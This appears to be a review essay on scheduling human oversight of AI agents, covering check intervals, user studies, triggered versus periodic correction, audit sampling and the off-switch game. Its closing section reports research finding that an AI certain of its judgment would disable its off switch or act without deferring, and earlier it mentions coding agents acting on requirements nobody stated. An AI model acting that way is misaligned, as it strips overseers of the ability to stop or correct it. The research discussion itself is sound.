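An interval half or twice the best one raises the total by only a quarter. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so a designer who overestimates that rate fourfold will choose an interval of 10 instead of 20, which also raises the total by only a quarter. This gives schedules an advantage, because the designer needs only a rough average error rate from past tasks, whereas a confidence threshold requires the agent to judge its current step.

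In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a similar rule for agents that redo everything since the last check whenever a check fails. When errors are rare and checks take fairly little work, the best interval is about √(*R*/*ε*). It is shorter than in the first formula because the agent also has to repeat the steps it got right. They tested the rule on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each of which used the previous result. The model got about 5% of steps wrong. They counted a check as 1, 4 or 16 steps' work and predicted that the best of the intervals they compared would be 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, which the measurements confirmed. When a check counted as 16 steps, the best policy was therefore a single check at the end, though the formula gives almost the same total work for an interval of 8.

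The checker in that experiment was a program that caught every error, which people don't do. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read a record of an agent's steps missed small errors that mattered. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not noticeably more accurate.

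If each check catches a mistake only half the time, a mistake goes uncaught for one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval. In the example above, the best interval drops from 20 steps to about 12, and the lowest total rises from 20 to about 35. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a person who misses a mistake once is still as likely to catch it at the next check.

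### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

These formulas treat the loss from a mistake as a fixed amount per step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues instead worked out the user's loss by watching people deal with mistakes. Eight participants each followed commercial agents through five tasks, such as filling an online cart with ingredients for a pizza and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four.

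Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One said the agent had strayed so far from what they wanted that the whole run was a waste of time. One of the agents let users take over while it worked, but six participants said they were still unsure when to check.

When a result was wrong, participants mostly dealt with it in the same way:

1. *Confirm:* look at the current state and decide whether it is right.
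2. *Diagnose:* if it is wrong, go back and inspect the steps one by one until the first mistake appears.
3. *Correct:* tell the agent what went wrong at that step.
4. *Redo:* wait while the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

A late check can therefore make both diagnosis and redoing longer, because there are more steps to look through and more to repeat.

### Placing the checks

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the user's expected time. Suppose the user knows that everything up to step *i* is right, and the next check comes after step *j*. Let T[*i*, *j*] be the expected time from there to the end of the task, and V[*i*] the lowest such time over all possible positions of the next check. Then

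T[*i*, *j*] = confirm + P(all right) × V[*j*] + Σ<sub>*m*</sub> P(first mistake at *m*) × (diagnose + correct + redo + V[*m* − 1]).

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The user diagnoses steps *i* + 1 to *m*, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. The last term is needed because the redone steps can fail too, so the user again knows only that every step before *m* is right.

There is always a check after the last step, and V is zero once the user has accepted the whole task. A computer can therefore work backwards from the end, finding the best next check from each step and reusing the results for earlier steps, a technique called dynamic programming. The computer can ignore correction time when choosing where to place checks, since the user has to explain each mistake no matter when they find it.

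The paper's example has five steps, with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a state, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take 1 unit of time. If the user has confirmed the first three steps, should the next check come after step 4 or only after step 5?

Start with a user who has already confirmed step 4. Only the final check remains, and there is a 15% chance that step 5 is wrong, which takes one diagnosis and one redo before the user is back at step 4:

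V[4] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V[4]), so V[4] ≈ 1.53.

Now suppose the user has confirmed step 3 and waits until step 5. The possibilities are as follows.

| What happened | Probability | Diagnose | Redo | Then continue from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 0.7225 | 0 | 0 | Finished |
| Step 4 wrong | 0.15 | 1 | 2 | Step 3 |
| Step 4 right, step 5 wrong | 0.1275 | 2 | 1 | Step 4 |

Adding 1 for the check gives

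T[3, 5] = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + V[3]) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53).

If waiting is the better choice, V[3] is the same as T[3, 5], and solving the equation gives about 2.39. A check after step 4 would instead cost

T[3, 4] = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (2 + 2.39) ≈ 2.96.

So the user should wait, because checking after step 4 adds more time on average than it saves. The check adds one unit of time in the 85% of cases where step 4 is right, and saves one redo in 15% of cases and one diagnosis in 12.75%. It would be worthwhile if redoing a step took more than about 4.8 units.

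The formula and the paper's figure don't quite match for earlier steps. From step 2, the formula gives 3.22 for waiting until the end and 3.67 for a check after step 3, but the next check in the figure comes after step 3.

The model assumes that the user recognises every wrong state and that time is all that can be lost. Neither assumption holds for the purchasing agent. The manager may overlook the ten-week delivery, and redoing the work can't recall an order the supplier has already shipped. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, which would add action gates to the schedule.

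### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. The agents were simulated, so that every participant saw the same speed and the same kinds of mistake. The mistakes came from real failures, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock. The model placed the checks using these figures:

| Task | Steps | Success rate per step | Time to redo a step |
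|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds |
| Cooking in the game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds |

Each participant did every type of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for Overcooked. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most (77%) disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work.

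The time saved depended on when the agent made its mistake. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle. They increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time, since they had to consider only the most recent steps.

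This is good evidence that one check at the end is often too late. But the experiment had no condition in which users checked every step, checked at equal intervals or answered requests from the agent, so it can't show that the model's schedule is better than any of those. The comparison also favoured intermediate checks because both versions of each task contained a mistake. At the success rates in the table, about a third of tasks would have none, and extra checks would only slow those down. Some real tasks would contain two or more mistakes, though, which might make early checks more valuable.

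Most of the benefit of a good schedule seems to come from choosing a sensible number of checks rather than from their exact positions. Zhou and colleagues simulated placing checks at random, with every step equally likely to get one, and ran each version 5,000 times. Tasks took much longer with too few or too many checks. With the right number, random placement was only slightly slower than the model's schedule. The gap may be small partly because every step in a task had the same success rate, so there were no especially risky steps where the model could place checks.

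Users may not like a schedule that is right on average. Some participants considered shopping trivial and wanted few checks, although it had the highest error rate per step. They wanted more checks on important tasks, such as planning a trip, but in the model, a task's importance affects the schedule only if mistakes also take longer to fix.

### When the schedule changes during the task

The model can also give each step its own success rate. In another simulation of a 16-step task, the success rate was 90% for steps 1 to 5, 75% for steps 6 to 9 and 95% for steps 10 to 16. The model's schedule had checks closer together in steps 6 to 9. When Zhou and colleagues gave all the steps the same rate and varied it, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step at 70% or below, and only the final check at 99%. So as agents become more reliable, the schedule that saves the most time gets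 closer to a single check at the end, which participants disliked.

A designer can take these rates from records of how often each kind of step fails, without relying on the agent's self-assessment. Collecting the records may require some checks partway through, because the more steps follow a given step, the less the final result reveals about it. Emadi gives the example of a chip factory with 50 stages. Under one set of assumptions, test results from 10,000 finished wafers can show how well a stage performed only if that stage is within about 47 stages of the end, so the factory needs at least one earlier inspection. If the evidence fades more slowly, the limit is 72 stages and a final test is enough.

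Emadi also proves that when evidence fades equally at every stage, evenly spaced inspections make the hardest-to-judge stage as easy to judge as possible. When evidence fades faster at some stages, inspections should be closer together there. Emadi's aim is to learn which stages cause failures rather than to save a user's time, but a scheduler needs the resulting rates.

The success rates can change while the agent works. After a mistake, the model in *When Should Users Check?* can work out a new schedule for the remaining steps. It can also start with low rates, so that checks are frequent at first, and raise the rates as the user corrects the agent's early mistakes. One participant compared this to a manager closely checking a new employee's work until the employee has done it correctly several times.

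If a designer uses the agent's confidence in each step as that step's success rate, the schedule effectively becomes a demand-driven rule. This rule accounts for how small doubts add up over a long task, which a confidence threshold for single steps does not.

But the rule still depends on the agent's confidence being a useful predictor of success. In several of the coding and research tasks described earlier, confidence midway through barely predicted whether the agent would succeed. Recalculating the schedule from such confidence would move the checks without placing them any better. The experiment with 48 people used fixed success rates, so it didn't test updating during a task.

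### Answering questions in batches

A schedule can also set when a person answers questions, even if the agents decide what to ask. Suppose the manager's purchasing agents produce 12 questions in a nine-hour day. Each interruption loses the manager 10 minutes of work, and each answer takes one minute. Answering every question as it arrives uses 12 × 11 = 132 minutes, while answering them in three batches uses 3 × 10 + 12 = 42 minutes.

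The agents pay for this by waiting. With a batch every three hours, a question waits an hour and a half on average, which is half the interval, just as with an undetected fault. The inspection formula therefore gives the best time between batches too:

√(2 × cost of an interruption / (questions per hour × cost of an hour's wait)).

If delaying one purchase by an hour matters as much as five minutes of the manager's time, the manager should answer questions about every hour and three quarters. If it matters only as much as one minute, about every four hours is enough. The interval can be longer for agents that have other work to do, because they lose less by waiting. Agents can still send urgent questions to the manager immediately.

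*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment in which 237 people were randomly assigned to receive their phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who received them in three batches a day reported feeling more attentive, more productive and more in control of their phones than those who received them as usual. They also reported a better mood and less stress.

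*Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a summary of the study, attributes the benefits to the fixed schedule. That fits the labelling experiments Blackwell describes, in which a steady rhythm was less stressful than irregular interruptions. But batching also reduces the number of interruptions, and this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of predictability. Participants also rated their own productivity, and delaying a message from a friend doesn't hold up a purchase, as delaying an agent's question can.

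### Keeping people in practice

Someone who only supervises a reliable machine can become bad at noticing when it fails. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether taking over briefly helps. Participants in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automated system looked after the engine readings, and they had to notice when the automation failed. The experiment lasted three 30-minute sessions.

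Everyone in one group took over the engine task for a scheduled 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring the automation poorly took over. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout. All the groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes with automation. When the automation resumed after the 10 minutes of manual control, both groups that had taken over detected significantly more failures than before.

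The planned return was a fixed schedule, since it happened regardless of how well the person or the machine was doing. An agent that asks only when in doubt will ask less often as it improves, so the manager gets less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. A company could have the manager make one purchase in twenty by hand, from comparing quotes to placing the order. It is uncertain whether this would help as much as the planned return did in the simulator, because judging a supplier is a different skill from watching engine readings. Approving a finished order would probably help less, since the people in the simulator did the whole task themselves.

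## Does asking on demand beat a fixed schedule?

Correcting on demand beats a fixed schedule in one simple case that control engineers have solved exactly. Devices such as thermostats and autopilots can correct a system at fixed intervals (periodic sampling) or whenever the error passes a limit (event-based sampling). *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares the two for an error that drifts at random until a correction resets it to zero. With the same average time between corrections, the mean squared error is three times as large under the fixed schedule.

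### An error that drifts

Suppose an agent keeps a company's inventory record. Each day the error in the record goes up or down by one, with equal probability, and a manual count resets it to zero. The three rules below each lead to one count every four days on average.

- **Count every four days.** The mean squared error is 1 after the first day, 2 after the second and 3 after the third, and the count on the fourth day makes it 0. The average is 1.5.
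- **Count when the error reaches 2 in either direction.** After one day the record is always off by 1. After the next day it is either right again or off by 2, in which case a count resets it. The squared error therefore alternates between 1 and 0, and the average is 0.5.
- **Count at random, with a 25% chance each day.** If the average is *v*, a day's drift raises it to *v* + 1 and there is a 75% chance that no count follows. So *v* = 0.75 × (*v* + 1), which gives *v* = 3.

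The same ratios hold when the error drifts continuously. Choose the units so that the mean squared error grows by 1 per unit of time after a reset. With a reset every *h* units, the average over the interval is

(1/*h*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*h*</sup> *t* d*t* = *h*/2.

Now suppose the reset comes when the error reaches *d* or −*d*. The squared error is then exactly *d*², and since it grows by 1 per unit of time on average, the average interval is *d*². To match the clock, set *d*² = *h*. The error starts at zero after each reset and spends more time near zero than near the limits. Its probability density falls in a straight line on each side, from 1/*d* at zero to nothing at the limits, so the mean squared error is

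∫<sub>−*d*</sub><sup>*d*</sup> *x*² (*d* − |*x*|)/*d*² d*x* = *d*²/6 = *h*/6.

Åström and Bernhardsson didn't consider the random rule, but it is easy to add. For any rule that ignores the error, the mean squared error is *h*/2 plus the variance of the intervals divided by 2*h*. The clock's intervals don't vary, so it is the best rule of this kind. If corrections come completely at random, the variance is *h*², so the mean squared error is *h*, twice that of the clock and six times that of the limit.

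The second rule for the stock record requires the agent to know when the error is 2, but an agent that knew this could correct the record itself. A real agent has only an indirect signal, such as its confidence, so asking on demand could work much better or much worse than a schedule, depending on how well that signal tracks the error.

That signal can give many false alarms and still be useful. Suppose half the requests come when the error reaches a limit and the other half are false alarms at random moments, with the limit widened to keep the average interval at *h*. The mean squared error is then about 0.27*h*, compared with 0.5*h* for a fixed schedule. The fixed schedule does equally well only once false alarms reach about 86% of requests. Misses do more damage than false alarms, because if the signal never responds to some kinds of error, those errors keep growing, whereas a fixed schedule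 corrects every error within *h*.

### How far the result extends

Åström and Bernhardsson also compared event-based resets with an ordinary periodic controller, which pushes the error back gradually. That ratio is 4.7, but part of it comes from the reset being a stronger correction. When both methods use the same reset, the ratio is 3. The advantage was larger when existing error tends to produce more error, especially if corrections are far apart. An agent's mistakes can compound this way, as when a wrong assumption about a deadline affects every later choice.

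*Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) extends the result to a class of more complicated systems, again at the same average rate of correction. But in simulations in *Event-Triggered H∞ Control* (2015), one trigger gave no significant improvement over periodic sampling, while a better one needed almost 40% fewer measurements. Gleizer and Mazo point out in *Chaos and order in event-triggered control* (2022) that most studies in the field only prove a minimum time between events, which doesn't show that a trigger beats a well-designed schedule.

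The advantage is also an average, and it can disappear in the worst case. Antunes and Hespanha (2023), in *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ₂ gain of h∞ optimal periodic control*, measured performance by the largest error that a disturbance of a given size can cause. They proved, under mild assumptions, that no trigger can both guarantee a smaller worst-case error than the best periodic controller and send fewer measurements against every disturbance. A company therefore has less reason to prefer a trigger if it needs a guarantee about its worst purchase than if it cares about its average one.

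### Advice on a budget

An early experiment with learning programs compared ways to spend a fixed amount of help. In *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), a program that had mastered a game advised another that was still learning it. In Pac-Man, the teacher could suggest a move 1,000 times, which is about half the number of moves in one well-played game. The student played up to 1,000 games. Torrey and Taylor compared four ways for the teacher to use its advice:

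- **Early:** in the first 1,000 situations the student meets.
- **Important situations:** only when the choice of move matters enough. The measure is the expected score after the best move minus the expected score after the worst. If these are 900 and 700, the importance is 200.
- **Mistakes:** the student announces its move, and the teacher steps in only if the situation is important enough and the move is wrong.
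- **Predicted mistakes:** the same, except that the teacher predicts the student's move from its earlier play.

Correcting mistakes worked best overall, and advice in important situations was usually somewhat better than early advice. One type of student did no better with early advice than with none, and did best when the teacher spread its corrections over about 100 games. Other students learned most when the teacher used up its advice in the first ten games.

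Advice on predicted mistakes beat advice in important situations only when the predictions were good. In Pac-Man, it did better when the teacher predicted 79% to 86% of moves correctly, but slightly worse at 61%. In Mountain Car, a simpler task with a budget of 100 suggestions, the teacher predicted only 44% to 59% of moves correctly, and it had no advantage. Like the drifting error, these results show that a trigger is worth using only if its signal is good enough.

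Early advice is a fixed schedule that puts all the advice at the start, and Torrey and Taylor didn't test evenly spaced advice. They also tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, which favours the three methods that use a threshold. More importantly, the teacher chose when to give advice. It already knew the game and could tell which situations were dangerous, whereas an agent that asks a person for help has to recognise them without that knowledge. The teacher also had to watch every move, which would be a heavy burden for a person. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* builds on this work by counting the teacher's attention as well as the amount of advice, and by having student and teacher decide jointly when advice is needed.

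### AutoResearchClaw

Liu and colleagues varied how much human input AutoResearchClaw received and at which stages. The system takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper, and they ran it on ten topics in seven modes. Each valid paper got a quality score from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 5 counted as acceptance. The last column shows the acceptance rates as numbers of topics.

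| Mode | Stages with human input | Valid papers | Mean quality | Acceptance rate | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 3 (two early, one late) | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| CoPilot | 6 chosen points | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | 8, at phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |
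| Pre-Experiment | 3, all early | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3, all late | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted input beats both full automation and approval at every stage. But CoPilot's six points for human input were fixed in advance: literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design, analysis of results, the draft and the final quality check. The experiment therefore compares schedules with one another and doesn't test asking on demand.

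AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause is a demand-driven pause based on uncertainty. It learns its threshold from the researcher's past decisions, so it pauses more often at stages where the researcher has often overruled the system and less often where the researcher usually approves. SmartPause wasn't one of the seven modes. It may have been active in CoPilot, since one description adds "smart pauses" to that mode's six fixed points, but the results don't separate its contribution. Because SmartPause learns from approvals, it will also learn to stop asking if a tired researcher approves everything.

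CoPilot's lead is also less certain than it looks from the acceptance rates, which leave out topics that produced no valid paper. Over all ten topics, CoPilot had seven acceptances and Step-by-Step had five. If a missing paper counts as zero, the mean quality is 5.8 for CoPilot, 5.2 for Step-by-Step and 3.2 for Full-Auto, and CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.6.

Chance could explain much of a difference that small. Liu and colleagues say that one unlucky choice can dominate a whole run. In a separate test without human input, they kept the best of three attempts at each of the same topics, and mean quality was 5.62, compared with 4.03 for valid papers from single attempts.

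The input came from scripts of expert advice, not a live researcher, so nobody got tired or approved a stage without reading it. On one topic, the system had to compare ways of testing a statistical model on small samples. The automatic run reported identical results for all eight methods, and its paper scored 4. The script for CoPilot told the system to check that the methods gave different results, and that paper scored 8. The right advice can help a lot, but a researcher who had to notice the problem unaided might have missed it.

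Liu and colleagues say every mode received the same input at the stages it covered. If so, Step-by-Step got all the input from CoPilot's six fixed interventions, plus input at 17 other stages, most of it simple approval. They argue that these approvals added noise, but it isn't obvious why approvals would make a paper two points worse, which is another reason to suspect chance. The number of interventions is also uncertain, because their results table gives 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while their discussion of it gives 19 and 29. CoPilot needed about a quarter as many interventions as Step-by-Step by the first count and about two thirds as many by the second.

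Gate-Only, Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment each had input at three stages, so they allow a comparison of timing with the number of stages held equal. Gate-Only, which had input both early and late, produced ten valid papers and five acceptances. The other two produced eight and six valid papers, with three acceptances each. According to Liu and colleagues, early input makes the experiment feasible, and late input keeps the paper's claims in line with its results. This is modest evidence that the timing of a few checks matters, even when all are scheduled.

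*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes another research system, which has divergence triggers. It can pause when findings contradict each other, when the user's question has several readings, or when the next steps lead in incompatible directions. The paper benchmarks only the part of the system that analyses data, so it has no results on whether the system pauses at the right times.

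### When scheduled information did better

In one comparison, a fixed schedule performed best. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 115 coding tasks and 30 research tasks in three arrangements. In the first, the agent worked alone. In the second, called equal partnership, it exchanged questions and answers with a simulated user. In the third, the user supplied relevant information, prepared in advance, at a fixed turn.

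| Arrangement | Coding tasks solved | Research tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39.1% | 13.3% |
| Equal partnership | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Information at a fixed turn | 63.5% | 70.0% |

The fixed turn led to success on 27 tasks that had failed under equal partnership, but to failure on 13 that had succeeded. The net gain was 13 coding tasks but only one research task. Wu and colleagues attribute the new failures to input that came too early, repeated what the agent already knew or distracted it.

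An agent that has to ask can fail to ask the right question, whereas this user volunteered the right information every time. A manager could likewise state the deadline at the start of every purchase, but only after realising that it matters. The human also gave more input with the fixed turn, which raised their share of the steps from 22% to 27% in coding and from 7% to 14% in research. The result is good evidence for volunteering information known to matter, but it doesn't show that input is better timed on a fixed schedule than when a trigger prompts it.

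### Does uncertainty find the right step?

The most detailed evidence on when to help an agent comes from experiments in which programs gave the help. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) took 1,864 attempts by two agents at app-based, household and shopping tasks. They went back to every step before the last, tried each of four kinds of help separately, and let the agent finish the task each time, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. They could therefore see which step in each attempt was best for help and whether an uncertainty signal would have picked it.

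In the app-based tasks, uncertainty identified failing attempts fairly well. A classifier that combined 14 signals had an AUROC of up to 0.73 for one agent and 0.71 for the other. Uncertainty was much worse at identifying the steps within a failing attempt where help would be useful. When the help was guidance based on past failures, the best signal's ranking of steps typically had a correlation of only 0.15 with the actual benefit of help. That signal, the probability the model gave when asked whether its own step was right, was the most consistent at locating steps where help was useful, though it was among the weakest at detecting failing attempts.

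Li and colleagues also compared this signal with random timing, using the same number of interventions for each. When only one intervention was allowed, the step the signal ranked first was the best one more often than a randomly chosen step was, for both agents and all four kinds of help. So a confidence trigger can beat random timing, though weakly, which fits the earlier finding that confidence is a poor guide in the middle of many tasks. This doesn't show that it beats a fixed schedule, because evenly spaced requests also beat random timing in the drifting-error calculation.

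Help at a random step can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. On such tasks, it reduced the success rate by as much as 14 percentage points for one agent and 32 for the other. Li and colleagues therefore trained a trigger called VoS on the measured effects of help, and limited how often it could disturb successful attempts. The table compares VoS with always helping and with AUQ, an existing method that responds to low confidence. The figures are success rates for household tasks and average scores out of 100 for shopping.

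| Task and agent | No help | Always help | AUQ | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, Gemma | 74.5 | 76.6 | 74.9 | 82.6 |
| Household, Qwen | 52.5 | 69.0 | 68.2 | 71.1 |
| Shopping, Gemma | 66.7 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 72.6 |
| Shopping, Qwen | 62.5 | 63.9 | 61.4 | 65.6 |

AUQ did slightly worse than constant help in all four rows, while VoS did better in all four. Some of these gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the methods didn't use equal amounts of help. Still, the results suggest that designers who want to beat a crude schedule should train the trigger on evidence of when help works, not just on signs of uncertainty.

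The best moment to ask also depends on the kind of help. When the steps within an attempt were ranked by how useful help was, the orders for the four kinds of help were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.19. A trigger trained on corrections by a stronger model may therefore choose poor moments to ask a person. Few studies examine how the kind of help and its timing interact. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that researchers mostly study the choice, form and timing of an intervention separately.

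### What a fair test needs

None of these experiments compares a confidence or divergence trigger with evenly spaced requests while sending real people the same number of requests under each. ThriftyDAgger's user study did not test scheduled requests, and Zhou and colleagues' experiment with 48 people did not test requests on demand. A fair test would include both, and preferably a third condition with requests at random times. If the trigger beat random requests but not evenly spaced ones, its signal would carry some information, but not enough to justify replacing a fixed schedule.

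A fair comparison gives both versions the same number of requests, and there are two ways to arrange this. Suppose the agent that asks on demand makes 60 requests over 100 purchases. The designer could give the scheduled version 60 checks, spread over the purchases without regard to difficulty. This tests the whole trigger, including how well it picks out hard purchases. Alternatively, the designer could keep the number of requests for each purchase the same and change only their timing. If the on-demand agent asked three times about one purchase and never about another, the scheduled version would do the same, but at evenly spaced steps. This isolates the effect of timing within a task. The difference matters because a signal can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones without showing when one goes wrong, as Hathidara found.

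Equal numbers still don't mean equal burdens. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, give the example of two customer-service agents that each ask one question. One asks the customer to confirm their only order, which the agent could have looked up. The other proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve. To capture such differences, they score each question as

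1 + difficulty of reading + avoidability,

where the last two terms run from 0 to 1. Three clear and necessary questions therefore score 3, while three confusing and avoidable ones score 9. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this score 75% of the time.

A limit on questions can by itself reduce the burden on users. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer service tasks with simulated users. Limits of one to three questions cut the average burden from 29.5 to 13.7 on a 100-point scale, but task scores also fell, from 49.4 to 44.7. A rule based on the value of information did worse than unrestricted asking on both measures, with a burden of 30.7 and a task score of 47.4. A trigger with a question limit should therefore be compared with a schedule that has the same limit. Otherwise, the limit's effect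 may be mistaken for the trigger's, or the reverse. Because the users were simulated, the results don't include fatigue.

The same people should work under every arrangement, in varying order. Otherwise, one group may be more skilled or more patient. Real people are necessary because a simulated user does not show the stress of irregular interruptions or the fading attention of the Claude Code testers.

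The person should also see the same information and be able to give the same kinds of answer in both arrangements. If the agent asks a precise question on demand but the scheduled check shows only a long log, the test measures the effect of presentation as well as timing. Åström and Bernhardsson's ratio of 4.7, which fell to 3 when both methods used the same correction, shows how much this can matter. The way help is counted matters too. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* reports that when a robot picked up and placed a cup, people intervened in 6% of its steps with the paper's new method and 16% with EnsembleDAgger. But the new method sometimes asks a question instead of handing over the controls, and the researchers counted each such question as one step of human work. If an answer takes as long as ten steps of steering, the advantage could be much smaller.

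Finally, the test has to count misses, so someone must check the outcome of every task against separately established answers, including tasks in which the agent never asked. Failed runs must stay in the total, whereas AutoResearchClaw's acceptance rates leave out missing papers. Tasks should also fail about as often as they do in ordinary work, which was not the case in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

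Such a test would have to be fairly large. If agents succeeded in 70% of tasks under one arrangement and 60% under the other, researchers would need about 350 tasks per arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would need somewhat fewer if both arrangements used the same tasks.

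## What happens to mistakes the agent does not suspect?

An agent that asks only when it has doubts won't ask about a mistake it is confident in, such as the purchasing agent's assumption that only price matters. Krentsel and colleagues describe a related failure in coding agents, which sometimes act on a requirement nobody stated, such as deleting stored entries after thirty days. Once an agent has filled a gap with a requirement it invented, it no longer sees anything to ask about.

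Relying on requests also makes feedback one-sided, because people see only the cases the agent chooses to raise. Suppose it handles 10,000 purchases, asks about 1,000 and completes the other 9,000 by itself. The manager's answers show how often the agent was wrong when it had doubts, but not how often it was wrong in the other 9,000. An agent that gets 1% of those wrong and one that gets 10% wrong could send exactly the same requests. The manager will discover some of these mistakes later, such as a late delivery, but may never find out that the company paid 5% too much.

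### Checking a random sample

One remedy is for someone to inspect a random sample of the purchases the agent made without asking. Suppose each of the 9,000 has a 1% chance of being wrong, so about 90 are wrong. A 3% sample contains 270 purchases and, on average, 2.7 mistakes. The chance that it contains no mistakes is 0.99<sup>270</sup>, or about 7%.

A sample with no mistakes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If all 270 sampled purchases are right, the manager can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.1%. If three are wrong, the best estimate is 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 3.2%.

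Sampling prevents very few mistakes. About 87 of the 90 fall outside the sample, and the manager may find the rest only after the goods have shipped. But sampling does provide an estimate of the error rate, which the agent's requests can't supply, and a way to reset the confidence threshold.

With the earlier costs of 100 for a mistake and 5 for a question, the agent asks when its confidence is below 95%. Suppose it gave 500 of the 9,000 purchases a confidence between 95% and 97%, and 10% of these were wrong, accounting for 50 of the 90 mistakes. Acting without asking on these purchases costs 10 on average, twice as much as a question. Raising the threshold to 97% would add 500 questions at a total cost of 2,500 and, if the answers are right, prevent mistakes costing 5,000.

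A single 3% sample would include only 15 purchases from that group, too few to reveal the pattern. With the same 270 checks, the manager could inspect 20% of the 500 and 2% of the other 8,500, and would find 10.8 mistakes on average instead of 2.7. To estimate the overall error rate, the manager must then weight the two groups by size, because dividing 10.8 by 270 would give 4% instead of 1%. The manager should also keep sampling the larger group, since nothing else will reveal mistakes the agent makes at 99% confidence.

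The estimate also depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch. If they miss half, an error rate of 1% looks like 0.5%. A company can measure how many they miss by slipping known mistakes into the sample, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in Claude Code.

### Why an agent would leave a decision to a person

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent gains by letting a person stop it. In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Let U be the value of the action to the human, and let switching off be worth zero. A human who always chooses well allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best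 alternative, is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative. It is the value of information again, because the human's decision tells the robot whether the action is worth taking.

Suppose an order is worth 10 to the manager if it is right and −20 if it is wrong. The table shows the expected value of ordering at once and of leaving the decision to the manager. The last column is for a manager who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

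| Agent's confidence in the order | Order at once | Manager always right | Manager wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6.35 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.98 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.40 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

With a perfect manager, the gain from waiting shrinks from 6 to zero as the agent becomes certain. With a manager who makes mistakes, the agent does better by ordering at once when it is more than about 97% confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving.

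In their own model, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain is

Δ = *σ*² × E[π′(U)] − |*μ*| × P(override).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is its slope. The slope is large when the human's decisions depend closely on the action's value. An override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess, and the subtracted term is the loss that overrides would cause if they happened at random. As *σ*² shrinks, the benefit of waiting shrinks too, until the possible harm from a mistaken override outweighs it.

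Later work reached similar conclusions with fewer assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

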